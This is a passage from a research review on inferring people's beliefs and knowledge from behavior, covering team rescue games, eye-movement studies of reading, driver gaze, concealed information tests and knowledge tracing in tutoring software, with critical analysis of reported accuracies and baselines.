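Soares and colleagues built ToMCAT, one of the six systems, and describe how it identifies the player with the reversed instructions. The system records when a victim comes into a player's view and which block the player then puts down. A player who has just seen a regular victim and puts down block 1 probably has the reversed instructions. But the team may have settled on one meaning for everybody, so ToMCAT also estimates which one the team is using. It assumes that players notice every victim who appears on their screen and remember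 each one for about five seconds.

In tests on 52 missions, held out of training one group at a time, ToMCAT named the right player 65% of the time. On 12 other missions, it was right on five and human observers' combined answers were right on four, the number expected from random guessing. Random guessing would get five or more right 37% of the time, so this smaller test doesn't show that either ToMCAT or the observers can do the task.

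Most of ToMCAT's mistakes involved players who hardly used the blocks or who gave them meanings of their own. One player used block 2 to mark rooms with rubble to clear. The system treated this as evidence of reversed instructions because no victims were nearby.

The 12 missions were probably half of the 24 that Freeman and colleagues used, since the numbers of teams match. The two papers can both be right, because Soares and colleagues used only the observers' last answers and counted a mission as wrong if all three observers disagreed. But if the missions do overlap, people's lead on this question disappears on half of them under a different scoring method, so it is not strong evidence that people are better at recognizing false beliefs.

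### Why people won one comparison and lost the other

The task is probably part of the explanation. When one person plays alone, much of the evidence is in habits that a program can count, such as how often she walks past a silent room. Huang and colleagues suggest that their observers couldn't keep track of all these details in a fast game and got tired after hours of watching. In a team, players also talk. If one of them says she has marked a victim with a 1, anyone listening learns at once what she thinks block 1 means. The human observers heard these conversations, while the version of ToMCAT that Soares and colleagues tested did not use speech.

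In each comparison, the AI systems and the people also had different data. The systems mainly used event logs, which record exactly what players did and when, while the people watched video. Giving the people a summary of the log, or giving the systems the video, might have improved their results. Without a test that gives both the same information, nobody can tell how much of either result comes from better reasoning.

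The human baselines also depend on very few people. Both studies used three observers, though only two made the room predictions in the team study. In the single-player study, the observers' accuracy at recognizing training ranged from 59% to 66%, so the best observer did slightly better than the weakest AI system. These observers knew the experiment well, and ordinary viewers might have done worse. All six AI systems took part in the team study, but the single-player comparison included only three, because developers could choose what their systems would infer. A developer whose system was bad at recognizing training could have left that task out, which would make AI look better in the single-player study, where it outperformed the observers.

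ASIST later tested AI systems that advised teams during missions, and *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports some evidence of better performance along with some negative effects.

### Tests with language models

The systems in both ASIST comparisons predate current language models. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) tested an early one, GPT-4, on 30 people playing a cooking game with a simulated robot. The players could see only part of the kitchen. Every 30 seconds the game stopped and they answered questions, such as where the nearest tomato was. GPT-4 had to predict their answers. The researchers controlled what each player could see but did not assign particular facts, so the predictions were judged against the players' own answers.

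Hand-written rules used the player's position and direction to estimate what she had seen, and GPT-4 then answered the questions from that estimate. A second set of rules answered them about as well, and neither method scored above 50–75%. Assuming that players knew the true state of the kitchen would have predicted their answers about as well as the rules did. Kolb and Feigh explain that players usually saw the relevant changes soon after they happened but didn't always remember them. An estimate based on what a player had seen couldn't predict her answers about things she had forgotten.

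No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a current language model the ASIST test, in which researchers assign facts to real people and the model must infer from their behavior who knows what. Several studies are similar, but each differs in an important way.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a system for a robot that follows a person around a house where somebody has moved most of the objects. The system estimates where the person thinks each object is. The researchers ran it on a real robot but measured its accuracy only with simulated people, whose beliefs they could read from the simulator. The system uses a language model only to choose which moved objects matter to the person's goal.

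*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the ASIST test. In each of ten groups, three people saw different side views of a Lego structure and had to tell a fourth, who saw none of them, how to build it. Human annotators wrote down each group's speech, gestures and moves from recordings, and language models had to infer from these records what the group had come to agree on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the task is a challenge for current models. The task differs from the ASIST experiments because the models had to infer shared beliefs rather than who had seen which view. The participants were also trying to tell one another what they knew, whereas the players in the beeping experiment revealed it unintentionally.

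Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, used a language model to label what the speaker meant and what the listener understood by each of about 13,000 expressions in recorded conversations between people with different maps. Complete misunderstandings were rare. The participants were assigned their maps but not their interpretations, so this is a different kind of test from asking who had which map.

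Games with hidden roles also control what people know, because a player's card determines her secret information. *InMind* (2025) includes a test in which language models infer players' roles from 25 recorded games of Avalon. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) asks multimodal models to judge whether players are telling the truth in Werewolf. In that game, one player's action can change another's role during the night, and the answer key uses the final role. A player who doesn't know her role has changed can therefore sincerely say something false, and a model that correctly inferred her belief could still be marked wrong.

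## Eye movements, reaction times and other bodily signals

People usually read a text faster the second time because they already know roughly what it says. Meiri and colleagues (2025) used eye-movement recordings from 180 people to test whether a program could distinguish a second reading from a first. As in the rescue games, the researchers knew the correct answers because they had chosen what each person read and when.

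### First and second readings

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds (a fixation), then jump to the next in about 30 milliseconds (a saccade), as Hadar, Shubi and colleagues explain in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025). An eye tracker records only where the eye is pointing, up to a thousand times a second, so software has to group these points into fixations and saccades. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues warn in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026) that the start and end of a fixation can vary greatly with the grouping method and its settings.

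Programs that analyze reading usually summarize the fixations in a few features, such as how long the eyes first stay on a word, how long they spend on it in total, how often they skip words and how often they jump back. It is also useful to measure how much a reader slows down for long, rare or unexpected words. On a second reading, one would expect shorter stops, more skipped words and fewer jumps back.

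Given a single recording, the best program could tell whether it came from a first or second reading 70.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% for reading speed alone. When the program had two recordings and had to pick the second reading, it was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 87.7% for speed alone.

Random guessing would be right half the time in either version, so reading speed accounts for most of the program's success. Adding eye tracking removed only about one in nine of the errors made using speed alone when the program had one recording, and nearly one in three when it had two. A stopwatch can measure reading speed, and an e-reader can estimate it from page turns, so most of what this test reveals about a reader can be learned without a camera.

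The second recording helps so much because people read at different speeds, and a quick reader's first pass can look like a slow reader's second. Comparing two recordings of the same person removes that difference. But this comparison requires knowing that the person read the text twice, which is usually what an investigator would want to find out.

### Comprehension

It is harder to tell whether someone has understood a text than whether she has read it. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes this harder problem. A program has to predict from a person's eye movements over a passage whether she will answer a question about it correctly. The benchmark tests each program on new readers, on new texts, and on both at once.

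Each score in the table is the probability, in percent, that the program rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50. In the OneStop data, adult native speakers read newspaper articles in English and answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph. SB-SAT is a smaller set of recordings, with 95 readers and 20 questions. The OneStop scores come from EyeBench's overall results, which combine the three kinds of test, and the other scores come from EyeBench's *SBSAT RC*.

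| Program | OneStop, combined | SB-SAT, new readers | SB-SAT, new texts | SB-SAT, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 49.6 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Text only, no eye movements | 61.1 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| Text and eye movements (MAG-Eye) | 62.9 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| Text and eye movements (RoBERTEye-W) | 61.4 | 59.9 | 52.5 | 56.1 |

MAG-Eye has the best score on OneStop, but its 62.9 is weak evidence that eye movements reveal comprehension, because the text-only program in the second row scores 61.1 without any information about the reader's behavior. That program does well with new readers because it has learned from other people's answers which questions are hard. On new texts, where it can't have learned this, it does worse than guessing. The text-only program's score also drops on the German passages in EyeBench's *PoTeC RC*, from 62.5 on new readers to 48.2 on new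 texts.

RoBERTEye-W scored above 50 in all the SB-SAT tests, so it may be getting real information from eye movements. But its scores varied by about four or five points across parts of the data, which is about as large as its lead over guessing on new texts and readers.

In *LEXIC*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller program that uses fixations, pupil size, and the length and frequency of each word. On OneStop, it scored 52.9 on new texts, 55.4 on new readers and 52.0 on both, on the same scale. Readers answered 81.2% of these questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would be right far more often than a program this weak could be. Without the word features, it scored almost the same on new texts (52.0) and new readers (52.1), so part of its advantage on new readers may come from recognizing passages with hard questions. It runs in 1.4 milliseconds on a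 laptop, which is fast enough for an e-reader that adapts to its user, but its predictions are currently too weak to be much use for that.

The best evidence that eye movements reveal something about what a reader took from a text comes from an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024), in which programs predicted which of four answers a person would choose. OneStop's wrong answers are of three kinds. One reflects a misreading of the relevant part of the paragraph, another is based on a different part, and the third has no support in the text. A reader who picks the first kind has usually misunderstood something specific, so predicting that choice comes close to identifying a false belief. On new texts, the text-only program scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing, and the best program with eye movements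 scored 29.4%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the best program was still wrong about 70% of the time, too often for a teacher to use it to find out what a pupil has misunderstood.

Shubi and colleagues suggest that eye movements may not contain enough information about a single question, or that programs may not yet use it well. The programs also have few wrong answers to learn from. Results on dyslexia suggest that limited information is at least part of the problem. One of EyeBench's neural networks scored 49.7 on OneStop comprehension but 83.4 on recognizing readers with dyslexia, a task on which reading speed scored 56.6. Dyslexia affects every line a person reads, whereas each question is about one detail in one paragraph.

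### Language proficiency and expertise

Eye movements are a much better guide to how well someone knows a language, which also affects how they read every line. Frenkel, Falah and colleagues (2026), in *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading*, predicted people's scores on English tests from their eye movements. The larger of their two sets of recordings covers 1,106 people reading English as a second language, who between them have 18 native languages. They tested the program only on people whose recordings it had not been trained on.

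On a vocabulary test scored from 0 to 100, guessing the average score for everyone gave a mean error of 9.9 points, and predicting from reading speed gave 8.5. Predicting from eye movements gave 7.6 if the program had recordings of other people reading the same texts, and 8.1 if it had only recordings of other texts. The method therefore works on new readers and new texts, but reading speed alone provides most of the same improvement over guessing.

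With the same texts, the predictions correlated with the vocabulary scores at 0.62, and a combined score from four other language tests correlated with the vocabulary scores at 0.55. The comparison favors the predictions, because the program had learned to predict that particular vocabulary score, while the combined score was not fitted to it.

Frenkel and colleagues also tested a measure called EyeScore, which doesn't need to be trained on test scores. It averages the eye-movement features of native readers and measures how closely a learner's features resemble them. This creates a bias against learners whose native language is less like English. They tended to get a lower EyeScore than others with the same vocabulary score, perhaps because they bring different reading habits. Subtracting the expected effect of the native language removed most of the bias and hardly changed EyeScore's correlations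 with other tests.

EyeScore gives very consistent results between one half of a person's reading and the other, but reading speed is just as consistent, so this doesn't show that EyeScore measures proficiency any better than speed does. Nobody has yet established whether a learner could raise her score by skimming, or whether the method works with cheaper equipment outside a laboratory.

Expertise in a subject is harder to recognize from eye movements than proficiency in a language. On EyeBench's *PoTeC DE* task, the best program scored 64.5 at identifying experts, compared with 50 for guessing. Predictions from reading speed scored 60.4, and predictions from the text alone scored 62.0. The text contains no information about who is reading it, so the text-only score probably reflects a larger number of experts in one subject than in another.

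### What a driver has noticed

Cars can already detect a driver whose eyes are closed or who is looking at a phone. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes how a car that also detected what the driver had noticed could warn her about a pedestrian she had missed, but not about one she was already watching. Drivers who get many needless warnings tend to stop paying attention to them.

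The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes the usual method, which uses one camera for the driver's face and another for the road. Software estimates where the driver is looking, finds the vehicles and pedestrians in the road view, and counts an object as noticed if the driver's gaze falls on it. Baker and colleagues' model of the student and the food trucks makes a similar assumption. On a real road, however, drivers sometimes look at an object without noticing it, or notice one without looking directly at it.

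Gaze is an imperfect guide to what a person has noticed. A driver waiting for a gap between cars may look straight at a cyclist and not register him because her attention is on the cars, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. People also take in almost nothing during a saccade, a rapid eye movement from one point to another, so a gaze that sweeps across a pedestrian is little evidence that the driver saw him. Drivers also know about things they aren't looking at, because they detect most of the objects in a scene from the corner of the eye and remember a car they saw in the mirror some time ago. Gaze is also hard to measure precisely, and a small error in the angle can move the driver's apparent gaze from a pedestrian to the truck behind him.

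In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had twenty people drive in a virtual-reality simulator and press a button on the steering wheel as soon as they noticed a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Four buttons indicated direction, and vehicles had a separate set, so the researchers could match each press to an object. Most earlier studies paused the simulation and asked drivers what was around them, which can't show when a driver first became aware of something.

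The rule that a driver has noticed whatever she looked at in the past ten seconds was right 46.9% of the time, less often than calling every object unnoticed regardless of where she looked (53.0%). The rule may have been at some disadvantage, because an object counted as noticed from the button press onward, even if the driver had last looked at it more than ten seconds earlier.

The researchers' own program estimates which objects a driver has noticed. Its input is an image of the scene that shows objects as plain shapes and the driver's recent fixations as dots, with older dots fainter. It was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for an earlier method based on hand-chosen features. With only five seconds of gaze instead of ten, its accuracy fell to 64.8%, which fits the idea that drivers keep track of things they are no longer looking at.

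However, the unnoticed objects were usually farther away and took up less of the view, so a program could classify many objects correctly from their apparent size alone. Biswas and colleagues compared only variants that used gaze, so it isn't clear how much of the 72.3% comes from the driver's behavior. About a quarter of the objects the program called unnoticed had been noticed, and warnings about those would still annoy the driver.

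The button presses are imperfect ground truth too. A driver who sees a child run into the road may brake first and press the button later, or never. People who know they must report everything may also search the scene more thoroughly than usual. But the presses at least come from the drivers themselves. For *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) recorded 23 people watching driving videos and had other people judge, from the viewers' gaze, what the viewers were aware of. A program's score on these recordings therefore measures only its agreement with those judges. In September 2026, *TransGaze-Object* was still working on the earlier step of predicting which object a driver in real traffic is looking at.

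### How precisely someone sees

Two people can both notice a moving light but differ in how precisely they know where it is. Vision scientists usually measure this precision by asking a person to tell apart pairs of very similar images over hundreds of trials. In continuous psychophysics, the person instead follows a moving target with a cursor, and researchers estimate her precision from how she follows it. The Vision Sciences Society's *Continuous psychophysics* mentions experiments using this method that showed people process motion toward or away from them more slowly than sideways motion.

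A simple case shows how precision affects tracking. The target moves at random, typically by 1 millimeter at each moment, and the person keeps a running estimate of where it is:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (where she sees the target − old estimate)

K measures how much she trusts what she sees. The best value of K is 0.62 if she typically misjudges the position by 1 millimeter, and 0.39 if she typically misjudges it by 2 millimeters, because more of each apparent movement is then her own error. Someone with poorer vision should therefore correct her cursor less at each moment and lag farther behind the target.

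A cursor can also lag because the person finds moving the mouse tiring or is wrong about how the target moves. If the person with the 2-millimeter error wrongly thinks that the target typically moves by 2 millimeters, her best K goes back up to 0.62, and she lags no more than the person with sharper vision. But her cursor wobbles twice as much, because errors in what she sees pass into her movements.

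Straub and Rothkopf (2022) use such differences in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*. Inverse optimal control is inverse planning for continuous movement. It estimates which combination of perceptual error, hand unsteadiness, reluctance to exert effort and beliefs about the target best explains the recorded movements. Like the method Wu and colleagues used on their simulated animal, it can allow for a person's mistaken assumptions about how things work.

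The best check on such estimates is to measure the same people's precision in the conventional way. Straub and Rothkopf did this, but they later reported in a correction that their code had multiplied the conventional estimates by √2 instead of dividing them by it, which made them twice as large as they should have been. The mistake didn't affect the models of tracking, but it does undermine the original comparison between the two methods.

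A newer version of the approach, presented in 2026, recovered the settings of simulated trackers with less than 5% error. Its results for people suggested that when a target is hard to see, they reduce the vigor of their corrections more than an ideal tracker would. Researchers using a method that assumes ideal tracking could mistake this caution for poor eyesight.

### Concealed knowledge

The concealed information test is designed for suspects, who, unlike drivers and readers, often have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose the police know that a burglar took a watch and have kept this secret. An examiner shows a suspect a ring, a watch, a camera, a laptop and a phone, and records her reaction to each. If she knows nothing about the burglary, the watch should mean no more to her than the other objects. If she took it, she will recognize it and may react to it differently.

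An uninformed person will react most strongly to the right object one time in five. With five such questions, each about a different detail, she has about a 6% chance of doing so on three or more and less than a 1% chance on four or more. These figures hold if the objects are equally striking and nobody has told her the details.

The concealed information test differs from lie detection. A lie detector examiner asks a suspect whether she committed the burglary and looks for signs of lying, such as a faster heartbeat, but an innocent suspect may show the same signs because the question frightens her. In the concealed information test, she doesn't have to say anything, and nervousness should affect her reactions to all five objects about equally. But the test can show only that she recognizes the stolen watch, and a witness who saw the burglar leave with it would recognize it too.

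In the reaction-time version of the test, a person presses "no" for every object, and tends to be slower for one she recognizes because she has to suppress the true answer. If she answers with a mouse, the cursor may drift toward "yes" before it reaches "no". Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro review eye signals in *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception* (2025). When people conceal that they know a face, they look at it fewer times but for longer. They also blink less, and their pupils widen at things they recognize. Findings about saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between points, contradict one another.

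Foucher and colleagues then tested whether a program could detect concealment. In their first experiment, 87 participants each picked a card numbered from 1 to 6 and then saw cards on a screen. They had to use only their eyes to reveal their card to a "partner", conceal it from a "referee" or make an "opponent" guess a different one. The partner, referee and opponent were symbols on the screen. In the second experiment, 36 people did a similar task with an experimenter sitting opposite them. The program used 60 features, 53 of them about the pupils.

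For people who were not in its training data, the model distinguished concealing from revealing with up to 74% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. When it also had to identify faking, its accuracy was at most 49%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Neither figure measures how well the program detects knowledge, because every participant knew which card she had picked, and the researchers analyzed only the moments when that card was on display. A test for knowledge would need people who didn't know the card, or at least a comparison of how someone concealing a card reacts to it and to the other cards. Unlike real suspects who know nothing, the participants who revealed their card were trying to send a signal with their eyes, perhaps by staring or blinking. The program may have recognized that signaling rather than the concealment.

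People can also try to beat the test. Foucher and colleagues note that experienced deceivers can easily manipulate heart rate and similar signals, and they hope that eye movements will be harder to control. But even a suspect who can't hide her reaction to the watch can try to produce the same reaction to the ring. She can delay every answer by about the same amount, or do mental arithmetic while looking at the other objects, since mental effort widens the pupils. If she succeeds, her reactions won't reveal which object she recognizes. The card players had no such training, so 74% may be too high for someone who has prepared.

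These machine-learning versions also don't appear to have been tested in real investigations. Evaluating them there would be difficult because the police rarely have an independent record of what a suspect knew, and a confession or conviction may itself depend on the test result. Suspects also have much more at stake than students earning course credit, and they may be tested months after seeing the watch, when some will have forgotten it.

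### When few people have the knowledge

A test that works well in the laboratory can mislead an investigator who uses it to find a few people in a large group. Suppose a confidential document has leaked, and 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have seen it. The company shows everyone a page and uses their eye movements to decide who has read it before. Assume the test is right 70.2% of the time both for those who have seen the page and for those who haven't. The 70.2% is Meiri and colleagues' figure for overall accuracy, so the two rates could differ.

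Of the 50 employees who have seen the document, the test flags about 35 and misses about 15. Of the 950 who haven't, it wrongly flags 29.8%, or about 283. Only 35 of the 318 people flagged, or 11%, have therefore seen the document. Someone the test flags is still about twice as likely to have seen it as an employee chosen at random, but if the company accused everyone flagged, it would be wrong about eight of every nine people.

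The next table repeats the calculation for other groups, and for a test that uses only reading speed and is right 66.6% of the time.

| Share of the group who have seen it | Share of those flagged who have seen it, speed only | Share of those flagged who have seen it, eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 70% |
| 20% | 33% | 37% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The top row is like a laboratory experiment in which half the recordings are second readings. In the other rows, the base rate matters much more than whether the measurements come from a stopwatch or an eye tracker.

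The company could test people on several pages. Each flag multiplies the odds that a person has seen the document by 0.702 ÷ 0.298, or about 2.4. The odds start at 1 to 19, so someone flagged on five pages out of five would have a 79% chance of having seen it if the test's mistakes on different pages were unrelated. But they are related. An employee who always reads quickly will look as though she has read every page before, so testing her on more pages will make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Recordings of her reading other, unfamiliar texts would help more, because they would show how fast she normally reads.

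## Student records: estimating what a learner knows

Tutoring software often has hundreds of answers from the same student, whereas the company in the leaked-document example had only a few pages of reading from each employee. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) published 1.7 million answers that 5,000 students gave to mathematics problems on one platform, about 344 per student.

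The software can also usually assume that a student who opens an equation wants to solve it, which removes much of the ambiguity between what she believes and what she wants. If the software estimates that she can add fractions, it can then check that estimate against her answers to the next few fraction problems. These advantages helped make tutoring the first common application to estimate what people know from their behavior, which it has done since the 1990s.

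### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating what a student knows from one problem to the next. Corbett and Anderson's classic Bayesian version treats each skill, such as adding fractions, as something she either has or lacks. It needs four probabilities:

- Initial knowledge: she has the skill before the first problem (0.40 in this example).
- Guess: she answers correctly without the skill (0.20).
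- Slip: she answers wrongly despite having the skill (0.10).
- Learning: she acquires the skill while working on a problem (0.15).

Suppose she gets the first problem right. The probability that she has the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the estimated probability that she has the skill rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. If she lacked it, there is a 15% chance that she has just learned it, which raises the estimate to 0.79.

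She gets the second problem wrong. The probability that she knows the skill but slipped is 0.79 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the probability that she doesn't know it and answered wrong is 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.17. The estimated probability that she knows the skill falls to 0.32, and the learning step raises it to 0.42. Her predicted probability of getting the third problem right is 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.20 = 0.49. Developers can compare such predictions with students' actual answers.

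| Her two answers | Estimate after the first | Estimate after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, right | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Right, wrong | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The order matters because a right answer after a wrong one may mean she has learned something. With these settings, a tutor that moves on when the estimate reaches 0.95 would do so after two right answers. The four-parameter version cannot represent forgetting.

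Developers choose the four values by fitting them to other students' answers, so the problem of identifiability arises again. In one class, 40% of students might have the skill at the start, while the rest guess correctly one time in five. Another class, in which 53% have it and nobody guesses correctly, would have the same average score on every problem if its slip and learning rates were the same. Individual records can distinguish the two, because in the first class a quarter of the students who get the first problem right get the second one wrong, compared with a tenth in the other class. But software fitted only to the averages could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about how many students have the skill.

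### Neural networks and prompted language models

Bayesian knowledge tracing usually follows each skill separately. Deep knowledge tracing, introduced in 2015, instead gives a neural network a student's whole sequence of answers. The network can learn from other students' records that people who struggle with decimals often struggle with percentages, even if nobody has labeled the two skills as related. Later networks also learn which earlier answers matter most for the next prediction. But these networks spread their estimate of what a student knows across internal values that a teacher can't read.

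*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with language models on 1,600 students from a mathematics platform. Each system used a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next one would be right. The training data included none of these students.

| System | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Always predicting a right answer | 66.5 |
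| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8 |
| SAKT, a later tracing network | 72.7 |
| The researchers' own tracing network | 72.8 |
| Llama-1B, trained on student records | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 58.6 |

The best network beat the baseline by about six percentage points. As with the programs that predicted reading comprehension, some of that gain probably comes from information about which questions are hard, since the networks' data included other students' answers to the same questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say their baseline uses each question's average, which would account for difficulty. But its score equals the overall share of right answers, so it may not adjust for individual questions at all.

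The language models in this comparison were small or already old, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Training on student records seems to have mattered more than size, since it brought the smallest language model close to the specialized networks. In *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*, Pavlik and Eglington found simpler models that outperformed both deep knowledge tracing and SAKT. These were logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of facts about a student's record into a probability.

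Worden and colleagues tested four larger open models, which scored only one to five points above the 51.3% achieved by always predicting a right answer. Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 85.4% of the right answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones, because it predicted that nearly everyone would succeed. A tutor with this bias would miss most of the students who need help.

### Tutoring conversations

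A language model can read a whole conversation, not just a record of right and wrong answers. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) treated each question from a tutor as a small test. Their method, LLMKT, trains a language model to estimate the student's mastery of the skills the question requires, and uses those estimates to predict whether the reply will be right.

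They tested it on 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, and on a larger set in which GPT-3.5 played the student. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Method | Real students | Simulated students |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner outcome | 57.8 | 52.6 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 51.0 | 60.7 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 52.6 | 59.9 |
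| LLMKT | 58.0 | 68.4 |

With real students, LLMKT's yes-or-no predictions were no better than the baseline. It still gave a right reply a higher probability than a wrong one 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned something about the students. The simulated students may have been easier to predict because a language model's mistakes are more regular than a child's, but LLMKT also had far more of their conversations to learn from.

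Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, used a larger set of real conversations, with human tutors. Their method has a language model estimate the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next question separately, then combines the two:

probability of a right reply = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

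The parameter α sets how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predicted chance of a correct reply. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of replying correctly. The method correctly predicted whether a reply would be right 64.3% of the time, and ranked a right reply above a wrong one 65.3% of the time. LLMKT scored 64.2% and 64.9% on the same conversations, so separating ability from difficulty hardly improved the predictions. The study does not report how accurate it would be to always predict the more common outcome.

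The separation was meant to make the estimates easier to interpret. Estimated ability rose steadily as students practiced the three most common skills, which Huang and colleagues consider a good sign because people normally improve with practice. By contrast, LLMKT's estimates for the 15 most common skills in the Khanmigo conversations rose for five, fell for five and stayed about level for five. But a program that simply raised its estimate after every exchange would also produce a steady rise. In one conversation, a student looked at a bar divided into four boxes, three of which together stood for 15. He got four of the tutor's five questions wrong, including the last, on how many boxes the 15 covered, yet his estimated ability rose from 0.22 to 0.63. He may have been learning despite his mistakes, but nothing in the conversation confirms it.

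The ground truth in these studies is also uncertain, because a language model labeled which replies were correct. GPT-4o's labels were accurate for 76% of the final replies in the Khanmigo conversations.

Finding out why a student made a mistake is harder than predicting that she will make one. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 100 wrong or incomplete answers from real tutoring sessions. For each answer, the models chose among five causes, such as a slip in carrying out the right method or a "conceptual gap" (a wrong underlying idea), or answered that the transcript didn't contain enough evidence. Two researchers independently did the same and then settled their disagreements.

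The models agreed with the researchers' final labels at 0.52 to 0.60 and with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They were about as close to the final labels as the two researchers had been to each other before their discussion (0.59). But all three were biased toward diagnosing conceptual gaps. The researchers judged that 21 of the 100 answers couldn't be diagnosed, while each model labeled only nine or ten that way. In one case, a recording cut out after a student had correctly completed two steps of a division, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A tutoring company that checked one model's diagnoses against another's would miss such errors.

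### Reading the steps

A student's working can reveal more about what she knows than her final answer does. Suppose she is solving 2x + 3 = 6. If she moves the 3 across without changing its sign, she gets 2x = 9 and x = 4.5. If she moves it correctly but thinks that 6 − 3 is 4, she gets x = 2. Software that marks only the final answer records the same failure both times, but she needs help with algebra in the first case and subtraction in the second.

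Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths adapted inverse planning to this problem. Their program takes the learner's goal as known and infers what she thinks each action does.

*Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* describes a first laboratory test. Twenty-five people learned to steer a spaceship with unlabeled buttons, each of which either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. From time to time they had to plan and enter a series of button presses that would take the ship to a given place, and they recorded what they thought each button did. A program estimated those beliefs from the planned presses alone. For 73% of the plans, its best guess about the buttons in the plan matched the person's stated beliefs. When a plan fitted several beliefs equally well, the program tended to give them similar probabilities.

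Guessing would have done much worse, since each button had several possible effects. A program that assumes everyone has learned what the buttons really do would be a harder baseline, because participants had already been able to experiment with the buttons, but the early report doesn't include one. Across the two laboratory experiments in the full article, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2015), the program recovered learners' beliefs about as accurately as human observers did.

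The researchers also applied the method to a game in which students play a microbe and buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. From the purchases of 127 students at seven schools, the program inferred how many of each a student thought was ideal. These inferred beliefs predicted scores on a later biology test, and students who seemed to favor moderate numbers scored highest. This fits the game, in which a microbe needs both but wastes resources on too many. However, students who are generally good at science may both play better and score higher, so the result is only indirect evidence that the program identified particular beliefs.

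Some tasks reveal very little about what a learner knows, however good the program is. If a learner's flight plan never uses the third button, the program can't tell from the plan what the learner thinks that button does. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, includes a method for predicting how informative a game will be before anyone plays it. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information about players as a design chosen without the method.

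Rafferty and Griffiths's *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* describes a program that estimates six things about each person. Four are tendencies to make particular algebra errors, such as leaving a sign unchanged. The other two are how often the person miscalculates and how efficiently she moves toward a solution (the β of softmax choice). The program could interpret over 98% of the steps people entered while solving twenty equations. Its estimates of how often people miscalculated correlated with their scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet, which is good evidence for that estimate, but the worksheet couldn't confirm the estimates of algebra errors.

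The method also works on fractions, where many students apply the same few wrong rules. *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2019) estimated students' tendencies to use two of these rules from two existing sets of solutions. The estimates were consistent with the strategies human annotators had identified.

### Whether a diagnosis helps

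In laboratory experiments with the original method, feedback based on the inferred beliefs made learning more efficient. *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2016) tested the algebra version on adults, most of whom had not studied algebra for years.

In the first session, participants solved 24 equations and the program estimated their skills. In the second, they watched a short video about one of five skills and practiced it. Half the participants, chosen at random, studied the skill the program had estimated to be their weakest, and the rest studied one picked at random. In the third session, everyone solved 24 similar equations.

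The 164 people who finished improved from an average of 12.4 correct equations to 16.6, but those who studied their weakest skill did not reliably improve more than the others. Since everyone received some feedback, the overall gain could come partly from practice with the equations.

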